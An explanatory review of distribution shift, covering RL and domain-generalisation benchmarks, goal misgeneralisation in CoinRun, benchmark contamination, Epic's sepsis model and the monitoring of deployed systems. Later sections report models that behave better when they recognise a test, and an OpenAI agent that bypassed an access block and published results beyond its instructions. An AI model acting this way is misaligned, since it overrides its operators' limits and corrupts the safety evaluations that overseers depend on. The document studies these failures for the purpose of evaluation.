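In every experiment of this kind, someone designs the schedule of changes, and that schedule can determine which method performs best. In Störck and colleagues' theory, an agent should discard an old estimate if it is further from the truth than the baseline is. Suppose the true value of an unvisited state is now 80, the baseline is 0, and the estimate was wrong by 5 when the agent last updated it, 200 steps ago. If the true value can drift by 0.1 per step, the estimate is wrong by at most 25, and the agent should keep it. If it can drift by 0.5 per step, the estimate could be wrong by as much as 105, and forgetting gives a better guarantee because the baseline is wrong by only 80. In the experiments, the pushing force on the cart could fall by 91% and the engine's power by 25%. Milder changes would have favoured methods that forget less.

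Researchers also tend to tune methods to the changes those methods will face. Dohare and colleagues chose settings for each remedy by its average accuracy over all 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Störck and colleagues tried several forgetting rates and baselines and used different ones for different tasks, although their method is meant for a system that runs only once. Bagus and colleagues describe such tuning in hindsight as common in the field. This tuning can show that good settings exist, but not that a developer could find them before the environment changes.

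Some experiments also give the training procedure information that a deployed system would lack. Dohare and colleagues reset the output weights of their ImageNet networks at every switch, and they acknowledge that this reveals when the task changes. In the language-model experiments, the optimiser and learning-rate schedule restarted with each new language. Bagus and colleagues warn that methods can come to rely on such regularities. For example, if old classes never return, a method can score well by discouraging the network from predicting them.

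Simulations also provide far more experience than many real settings. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where an agent can practise extensively and the environment changes little. One of their examples is a program that beat champion players of a racing game using a policy that had stopped learning. A health app that decides twice a day whether to send a message would need almost 1,400 years to make a million decisions, and its users may delete it if it experiments too much.

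## Experiments on fixed models tested on shifted data

Many deployed systems use models whose weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can study such systems by testing a fixed model on data from another place, another group of people or a later year, instead of on a random held-out sample.

### How large the drops are

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets with shifts that arose in real applications. The table gives the scores of models trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on six of them. The tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

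| Task | Shift | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identify animals in photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find wheat heads in photographs | New regions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Complete Python code | New software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |
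| Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |

Part of such a gap may arise because the new data are harder, not because of the shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to tell apart, so even a model trained in those regions would make more mistakes there. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second wheat model partly on images from the new regions and tested both models there. For the tumour slides, they compared results at the new hospital with results at the old ones, so the 23-point gap could include a difference in difficulty. The last row compares an average with the worst group, which would score below the average even if nothing had changed.

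The WILDS benchmark includes only data sets on which standard models did much worse after the shift. Some other data sets considered for it had real shifts but no appreciable drop in performance, including one for object recognition by self-driving cars in different places. WILDS is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can seriously harm performance, but it doesn't show how often they do.

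*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) has six tasks in which models are trained on past data and tested on later data. A model trained to classify American high-school portraits by gender, using photographs taken before 1970, was 98% accurate on portraits from that period and 80% accurate on later ones. For predicting deaths in hospital, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.73. The paper's summary gives an average drop of 20%, but its main results for empirical risk minimization (ERM) show an average drop of about 11.5 points, or 15% in relative terms.

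Performance didn't always get worse as the test data got further in time from the training data. Models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because fashions had partly returned to earlier styles.

### Later tests across time

*Drift Happens* (2026) presents its results in a grid, with a row for each possible training cutoff and a column for each test period. Each row shows how quickly a model goes out of date. A single split between past and future gives only one result, which depends on the date of the split.

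*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models did better on text from years close to their training data than on text from distant years. Their performance also dropped more when they were trained on the past and tested on the future than the other way around. Developers can only train on past data, so a study that averages over both directions will make deployment look easier than it is.

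If models go out of date in a regular way, the next model might be predictable from the previous ones. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested two ways of predicting it. Suppose one of a model's weights was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 after training in three successive years. Interpolation picks a mixture of these values, while extrapolation continues the trend to 1.6. On tasks including language modelling, news summarisation and satellite images, no method consistently did better than using the latest model unchanged.

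### Looking for what stays the same

Another response to shift is to train on several sources of data, known as domains, and keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is motivated by the idea that the relation between an outcome and its causes should hold when other parts of the system change, while other correlations may not. For example, smoking raises the risk of lung disease among patients at every hospital, but whether a lung patient gets a particular scan depends on local policy. A model that predicts disease from smoking is therefore more likely to work in a new hospital than one that predicts it from scans.

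The practical version of IRM chooses the model Φ that minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e in w)²]

Here R_e is the risk in domain e, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The number w multiplies the model's output and is fixed at 1. The slope is how quickly the domain's risk would change if w moved away from 1. If the slope is zero in every domain, the same final step is best for all of them.

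Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated IRM with coloured images of handwritten digits. A digit's shape predicts the correct label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour predicts the correct label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. A model trained with ERM relies more on colour than on shape, because colour is right 85% of the time in training.

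Suppose a model assigns a probability of 85% to the label that the colour indicates. This probability is too low in the first domain and too high in the second, so the slopes are about −0.087 and +0.087, and the penalty is about 0.0075λ per domain. A model that assigns a probability of 75% to the label that the shape indicates has slopes of zero but a higher average loss (0.56 nats instead of 0.42). The IRM objective is therefore lower for the shape model when λ is above about 19.

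Group robust training uses the domains differently. It is a simple case of distributionally robust optimisation in which the ambiguity set consists of mixtures of known groups, and it looks for

min over h of [max over groups g of R_g(h)]

On the toxic comments, this method raised accuracy for the worst group from 56% to 70%. That was the largest improvement Koh and colleagues found, but it was still far below the average of 92%. The groups in the test were also in the training data, so the method had trained on the groups that mattered in the test. It did no better than ERM at the new hospital, and on the new cameras it scored 23.9, compared with ERM's 31.0. Improving a model's performance on its worst training camera doesn't help much if the new camera differs from all the training cameras.

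IRM did worse still on the new cameras, with a score of 15.1. It beat ERM only on the toxic comments.

### The DomainBed comparison

Papers often reported that new training methods beat ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that inconsistent experiments made these claims hard to compare. They had helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to favour ERM. Their testbed, DomainBed, holds out one domain at a time from each of seven image collections, trains on the rest, and gives every method the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts. The first version compared nine methods and required training 45,900 networks.

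The table gives average accuracy in the held-out domains for four of the methods. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM | Group robust training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
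| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.1 |

No method improved on ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, however the researchers chose the settings. Their ERM models also beat the best published results they had found on four of the datasets. On PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM averaged 85.7%, compared with the previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to larger networks, careful tuning and training on altered copies of the images, and they acknowledge that other methods might also benefit from these changes.

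The coloured digits show why choosing settings is difficult. IRM averaged 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains, compared with 70.2% and 58.5% when they were chosen on the test domain. Models that use colour score well on a validation set from the training domains, so a developer relying on it will tend to discard the settings that make IRM work. Choosing on the test domain avoids this problem, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid benchmark, because a real developer has no labelled data from the domain where the model will be used.

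Every method for unseen domains must assume something about what those domains share with the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call all such assumptions untestable, but existing data can refute them, though it can't confirm them. The same is true of the i.i.d. assumption.

### Has later work overturned the result?

Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods on their six tasks, treating windows of time as domains. On five of the six tasks, at least one method beat ERM, but no single method did so consistently. EWC, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, was the best at predicting hospital readmissions (66.4%, compared with 61.3% for ERM) but scored ten points below ERM on satellite images. A developer can't reliably tell in advance whether a method will help or hurt.

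More recent papers do report gains, with qualifications:

- *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) states that combining several trained models, by averaging either their predictions or their weights, outperforms ERM on the DomainBed collections. In its own comparison each combination uses 18 models, so the improvement requires much more training.
- *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports beating ERM on every real data set, but chose its settings on the test domain.
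- *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives 85.5% on PACS for Fishr, a method that matches the variation in gradients across domains. ERM scored 83.8% and IRM 81.1%.
- *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) had the best accuracy in every domain of three collections when most of the network was frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs from PACS, their method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

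The DomainBed finding therefore holds only in a weaker form. ERM is no longer the best method if a developer can train many models, but methods that look for invariant patterns still don't reliably beat it on average.

However, an average may be the wrong test of IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trained text classifiers on data in which an actor was a misleading cue to the label, then tested them with the cue absent, with it present as in training, and with it reversed.

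| Cue in the test data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| As in training | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Reversed | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Averaged over the three conditions, ERM is more accurate than IRM, at 73% to 70%, because its gains from the cue make up for its failures when the cue reverses. IRM is the better choice only if a reversal is likely or would be especially harmful. In one set of runs, raising the penalty strength λ from 10 to 75 reduced the accuracy lost when the cue was reversed rather than absent from 14.6 points to 6.1, but overall accuracy on shifted data fell by 1.9 points.

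### When a better ordinary score helps

Despite the drops in these benchmarks, accuracy on familiar data can still be a useful guide to accuracy elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared the scores of many models on familiar and shifted data, using tasks that included ordinary object recognition and the satellite and animal images from WILDS. Scores were lower on the shifted data, but models that scored higher on familiar data usually scored higher on shifted data too, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a suitable scale.

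A developer choosing between two models can often pick the one that scores higher on familiar data, even though that score overstates how well it will do after the shift. This fits the DomainBed result, in which standard ways of improving ordinary accuracy made empirical risk minimization (ERM) hard to beat on unfamiliar domains.

The relationship was weaker on the tumour slides, and it can reverse if models rely on a misleading cue. With the coloured digits, a model that switches from shape to colour improves from 75% to 85% accuracy in training but falls from 75% to 10% in the test domain. Among models that differ only in how much they rely on colour, those with the best training scores would have the worst test scores.

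*ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar limit on methods that use unlabelled data to predict a model's performance after a shift. These methods failed when groups in the data had strong misleading correlations between attributes and categories. On groups formed without such correlations, by taking one category of PACS images at a time, the methods ranked results reasonably well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

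Large pretrained models still have trouble with shifted data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found misleading correlations significantly harder to deal with than other shifts, even several other shifts combined. Pretraining helped a great deal, raising the average score with one training method from 58 to 81 on data sets with artificial shifts and from 49 to 66 on real ones. But large pretrained models that did well under artificial shifts were often much less effective on the real data.

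### The coin at the end of the level

A policy can also learn a misleading cue, and may then behave competently but with the wrong aim. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

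The researchers then froze the agent's weights and put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but appeared to be trying to move right instead of get the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward always matched what the designers wanted, so it was not misspecified, and the agent scored badly by it.

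In every training level, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads right can take exactly the same path and collect the same 10 points. Their expected returns are therefore equal, and no amount of training on those levels would favor the first policy. Tests on thousands of new levels with different layouts, enemies and obstacles could also have produced excellent results, but if the coin was always at the end, they would not have shown what the policy would do when the coin was moved.

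Suppose a policy that moves right hits half of all randomly placed coins by accident. If 2% of training levels have a randomly placed coin, this policy averages 9.9 points and a policy that seeks the coin averages 10. This small difference now favours the intended goal. In the experiment, randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the test and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

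Small variations in training don't always stop an agent from relying on the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, placing it at random within a region in the top right corner. The agents kept using location as a cue unless this region was quite large.

In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this can hardly be called a mistake.

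An agent does not necessarily have one consistent goal. PPO trains a policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and a value network, which estimates how valuable each situation is. In CoinRun, the value network gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent moved through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

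### Which solution training favours

If two solutions earn the same score, something other than the objective decides which one a network learns. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result about Bayesian learning to argue that simplicity can be decisive. Suppose a simple solution has a loss higher by d per example than a complex one, and let c measure how much simpler it is. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is roughly

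c × log n − d × n

If d is 0.01 and c is 20, the simple solution stays ahead until about 20,000 examples. If d is zero, as it is for the two goals in CoinRun, the simple solution's lead keeps growing, so more data of the same kind makes the problem worse.

Neural networks don't learn by exact Bayesian inference, so this is only suggestive. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which training approached a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one with a lower loss. The simpler solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

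Some evidence suggests that further training can easily undo the training that makes a language model behave safely. Safety training may therefore change a model less deeply than the training that gave it its abilities. If so, a shift in the data could remove the safe behaviour but leave the abilities intact, much as the CoinRun agent could still play after the coin was moved but could not find it. The evidence supports this only indirectly, because retraining changes a model's weights, while a shift in the data gives a frozen model new inputs.

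### Test questions in the training data

All these experiments assume that the researchers know which data the model has seen. This is hard to guarantee for language models, which train on large amounts of internet text that may include the test questions and answers.

The guarantee for a held-out test holds only if the predictor does not depend on the test examples. Suppose a model can solve half of all new programming problems but remembers the answers to a fifth of the problems in a test. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% rather than 50%.

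SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, used to be a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

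The two faults make each other worse because flawed tests lower the score of a model that writes its own correct solution, while a model that has memorized the original programmers' solution can still pass. A higher score on such problems may therefore be better evidence of memorization than of skill.

Problems written after a model's training ends cannot appear in its training data. But they may also be harder or concern newer software, so a model could score lower on them because it has not memorized the answers, because the data has shifted, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need old problems that had never been published.

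### Models that recognise a test

A test can also stop being representative because the model detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Recognising a test affects the results only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of test cases, testers will measure a violation rate of 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure about 4%, and if it recognises 90%, only 0.5%, while the rate in real use stays at 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

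Training on such tests could also create the problem that CoinRun illustrates. If every case that earns a reward for good behaviour looks like a test, a model that always behaves well gets the same reward as one that behaves well only when the situation looks like a test. Mixing in cases that the model can't tell apart from real use would help, for the same reason that moving a few coins did.

Testers can compare how a model behaves when it shows signs of recognising a test and when it doesn't. This comparison misses any recognition that leaves no visible sign. The two sets of cases may also differ in other ways, since artificial scenarios are easier to recognise and may be more or less likely to elicit misbehaviour than ordinary ones.

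## What happened to deployed systems

Field studies often compare a deployed system's results with its developer's figures. The two sets usually come from different people and years, and are sometimes based on different definitions of success. A gap between them is therefore weak evidence that the data changed over time.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals had it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient records that three health systems collected between 2013 and 2015.

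*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for ranking patients with sepsis above those without it, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

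Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the results differed because the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. It also dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

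The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may order antibiotics, which can raise the patient's score. This improves the AUC without giving the doctor any warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up study in which the model did no better than chance on data from before patients received treatment or tests.

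Epic replied, in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that the researchers had ignored the tuning required before use and that Michigan's alert threshold was low. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it wouldn't raise the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. An editorial published with the study suggested that a model that works in one setting or period may not work in another.

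Epic's and Michigan's figures came from different hospitals and years and used different definitions of sepsis. Researchers would have to retest the model in the original three health systems, using the original definition, to show that its performance had declined over time.

### The effects of definition and place

Later studies help separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the hospital. In 2022, Epic released a second version of the model, which each health system trains on its own records. The table compares AUCs for both versions.

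| Source | Version | Where | Definition of sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | Several health systems | Billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | Michigan | Close to federal definitions | 0.63 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | Four health systems | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | The same four | Sepsis-3 | 0.82–0.92 |
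| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Nine hospitals in one system | Three standard definitions | 0.85–0.94 |

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the same model scores for 198,494 hospital visits against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance. Switching definitions alone therefore changed the AUC by up to 0.09.

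In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used one definition of sepsis in four health systems. Version 1 of the model has the same coefficients everywhere, yet its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. That spread is about as wide as the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The four systems collected their data over different periods between 2023 and 2025, so changes over time may have contributed to the spread, but the systems also treat very different patients. Version 2 did better in systems where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worse in specialist centres with more complicated patients.

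The study also supports Epic's point about tuning. To catch 60% of cases, version 2 needed an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

The definition and the move to a new hospital could explain the whole 2021 gap, even if no hospital's patients had changed since 2013. The 2021 result is therefore not evidence of ageing, though it doesn't rule it out.

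### When the patients changed

The COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients were in hospitals that already used a sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

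Part of this rise came from the cancellation of planned operations, which left fewer low-risk patients. If the drop in patient numbers had come entirely from patients without alerts, the share would have risen to 14% (953/6,634). The rest of the increase must have come from more patients with high scores. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many.

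This is good evidence that the model's inputs shifted rapidly, but the researchers didn't measure whether its accuracy fell. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts may not have been useful, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis.

### Do models age?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested whether models get worse as they age. They paired each of four common types of model with each of 32 data sets, giving 128 pairs. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of records ending on a random date, then tested it on records from a later date. They divided the later squared error by the error at the time of training and plotted this ratio against the model's age. They report that performance deteriorated in 91% of the pairs.

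This figure is not an estimate of how many deployed systems decline. The paper doesn't state how far the ratio had to rise for a pair to count. Two fields supply 26 of the 32 data sets, with 15 recording flight delays at American airports and 11 recording share prices. The deployments were simulated by replaying old records, so nobody acted on the predictions. The researchers excluded data with abrupt changes, so the test provides little evidence about events like the pandemic.

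Vela and colleagues argue that model ageing is distinct from data drift. On one data set, a neural network broke down after performing well for a year, while a linear model stayed accurate. This shows that the choice of model matters, but a model can't age on i.i.d. data, because its expected error is the same on every date. If the error rises with age, either the distribution has changed or observations close together in time resemble one another, which gives a recently trained model an advantage.

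The effect of a steady trend in the data depends on the model. A random forest, one of the four types tested, predicts an average of outcomes from its training data. If a share price climbs above every price in the training year, the forest can't predict prices that high, and its error grows as the price rises. A linear model that uses yesterday's price as an input can follow the same trend.

Some errors also rose and fell over the year. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher peaks of error than one trained on 12 months. An operator who tested such a model only once might mistake a seasonal rise in error for a lasting decline.

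Dutta and colleagues ran a more direct test in a working health system. They trained version 2 of the sepsis model on records from January to May 2023, froze it, and calculated its AUC for each week from mid-March to the end of August 2024. They detected no drift. The hospitals didn't show the scores to clinicians, so the model couldn't have influenced its own results.

But with about 240 sepsis cases a week, each weekly AUC has an uncertainty of about ±0.03. This check would reveal a large, sudden drop more easily than a slow decline, and 24 weeks don't cover a full seasonal cycle.

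### Health apps that keep learning

Some deployed systems update their policies as they run. Gazi and colleagues describe HeartSteps, a phone app that uses reinforcement learning to decide when to suggest a walk. Its first deployment was for inactive adults in the American Midwest. The second and third were for adults with mildly high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth was for adults with obesity in the Southwest.

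The designers expect people's responses to differ between deployments, partly because technology and society change within a few years. But the participants also changed, so a difference in results between the first and fourth deployments wouldn't show that people's responses had changed over time. Showing that would require following the same people or recruiting similar people at different times.

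During a deployment, the algorithm adjusts its policy as users respond. In a clinical trial, however, its learning rule and settings often have to be fixed in advance, since changing them could invalidate the results, so the app can adapt only in ways its designers have already allowed for. Between deployments, the designers analyse the data and can redesign the algorithm, for example by adding actions or sources of data.

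Each user also provides little data, so many systems pool the records of several users. Suppose a walking suggestion adds 100 steps for one user and 300 for the average user, and each measurement of the user's own response has a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. After 20 suggestions, an estimate from that user's data alone has a typical error of about 224 steps. Using the average instead gives an error of 200. An estimate halfway between the two has a typical error of about 150. Partial pooling combines individual and average estimates in this way, but if the average comes from an earlier deployment, it may describe a population that the app no longer serves.

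Designers can also shorten the algorithm's planning horizon, which reduces noise in its estimates but has the usual drawback of ignoring delayed harms. They can't check these choices by measuring regret, which, as Gazi and colleagues point out, requires knowing how well the best policy would have done.

### An agent that ran longer than its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a language model the company trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

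In one incident during an internal evaluation, the model bypassed a block on outside access and published results that it was instructed to share only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Because this happened in testing, it isn't an example of a model that misbehaved only after deployment.

OpenAI links the missed failures to a gap between tests and use. It says that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may not catch what a model does over longer ones, and that test conditions never match real use perfectly. On this account, the tests were unrepresentative from the start. OpenAI doesn't claim that the environment had changed over time or that the model had recognised its tests.

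A short test can be misleading simply because it is short. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action at each step, it will take that action in about 0.5% of 50-step tests but 39% of 5,000-step runs. The chance per step may also rise during a run. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the result is not. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

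The report gives no failure rates, and the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour. Replaying known incidents also provides better evidence about whether they will recur than about new kinds of failure.

### Monitoring, retraining and switching off

The most direct way to monitor a model is to score each prediction once its outcome is known. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* calls this prequential testing and notes that economic forecasters have long used it, but clinical prediction researchers had not yet adopted it. The weekly AUCs in Dutta and colleagues' study come close to this.

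Operators also need to decide in advance what result will make them act. *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives the example of a hospital that reviews a model every quarter and revalidates it if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the condition shifts by more than 10%. These limits have to suit the model, because one whose AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.73 would pass the AUC check despite a serious decline.

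According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for surveillance after deployment.

Vela and colleagues explain that retraining a model in decline requires a trigger, a reliable automatic procedure and recent labels. Retraining can also introduce new faults, which is why healthcare and other high-risk industries have often avoided automating it. The second sepsis model, which hospitals train locally, did better than the first at all four sites that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. But Epic had also changed the type of model, and no site used the new one without local training, so the study can't show how much local training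 contributed. Neither study compared a fixed retraining schedule with retraining only when accuracy falls, a comparison an operator would need to justify the fixed schedule.

A staged release limits harm while operators gather evidence. In a silent trial like the one Dutta and colleagues ran, the model makes predictions for real patients, but nobody sees the predictions. This measures accuracy cleanly but can't show whether staff would respond well to alerts. OpenAI's limited release is direct evidence that a later stage can reveal failures that tests missed, although it is only one case.

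A fallback rule specifies what happens when a system seems unreliable. Michigan's nurses and doctors went back to working without sepsis alerts. OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session and ask the user whether to continue. Such measures can suppress correct alerts or interrupt an agent that is doing nothing wrong. OpenAI made its first safeguards cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted Michigan's alerts but didn't measure whether patients fared better or worse without them.

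### Late, missing and altered labels

An operator can count alerts immediately but often has to wait to learn which were right. Suppose a hospital reviews a model every three months and judges it by deaths within 30 days of each prediction. If the model deteriorates just after a review, the hospital may need four months to see the full effect.

Monitoring can't detect a model's errors when the people who provide its labels make the same ones. Under Sepsis-3, for example, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If clinicians miss a case of sepsis and the model doesn't flag it, the records will show a healthy patient and a correct prediction.

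Clinical predictions are also performative, because acting on them alters the labels. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses cases where clinicians prevent the outcome that a model predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent 30 of these cases. The share of alerts that appear correct falls from 60% to 30%, and a hospital might respond to this drop by retiring a model that its staff were using well.

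The bias can also go the other way. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later cause the patient to meet the definition of sepsis, which helps make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues considered this possibility and found that the frequency of sepsis had stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites. They also pointed out that the new alerts had replaced older ones. Both facts make a large effect less likely but don't exclude it.

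Even a fall in the death rate can be misleading. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after staff began using an alert based on Epic's model. Greater awareness may have led staff to identify milder cases. If 20 of 100 recognised patients died before the change, and staff then also recognised 50 patients with milder sepsis who all survived, the death rate would fall from 20% to 13% even if the alert saved no one.

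Published cases are also a biased sample of deployments. A hospital whose model has worked for years without problems has little reason to write a paper about it, while a failure at hundreds of hospitals attracts attention. Dutta and colleagues' finding of no drift is an exception. The sample can also miss failures, because a hospital that never checks its model will have no decline to report. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review covering medical devices, lists underreporting and missing denominators among the weaknesses of surveillance data. Without knowing how many systems are in use, researchers can't calculate a failure rate from the number of reported failures.
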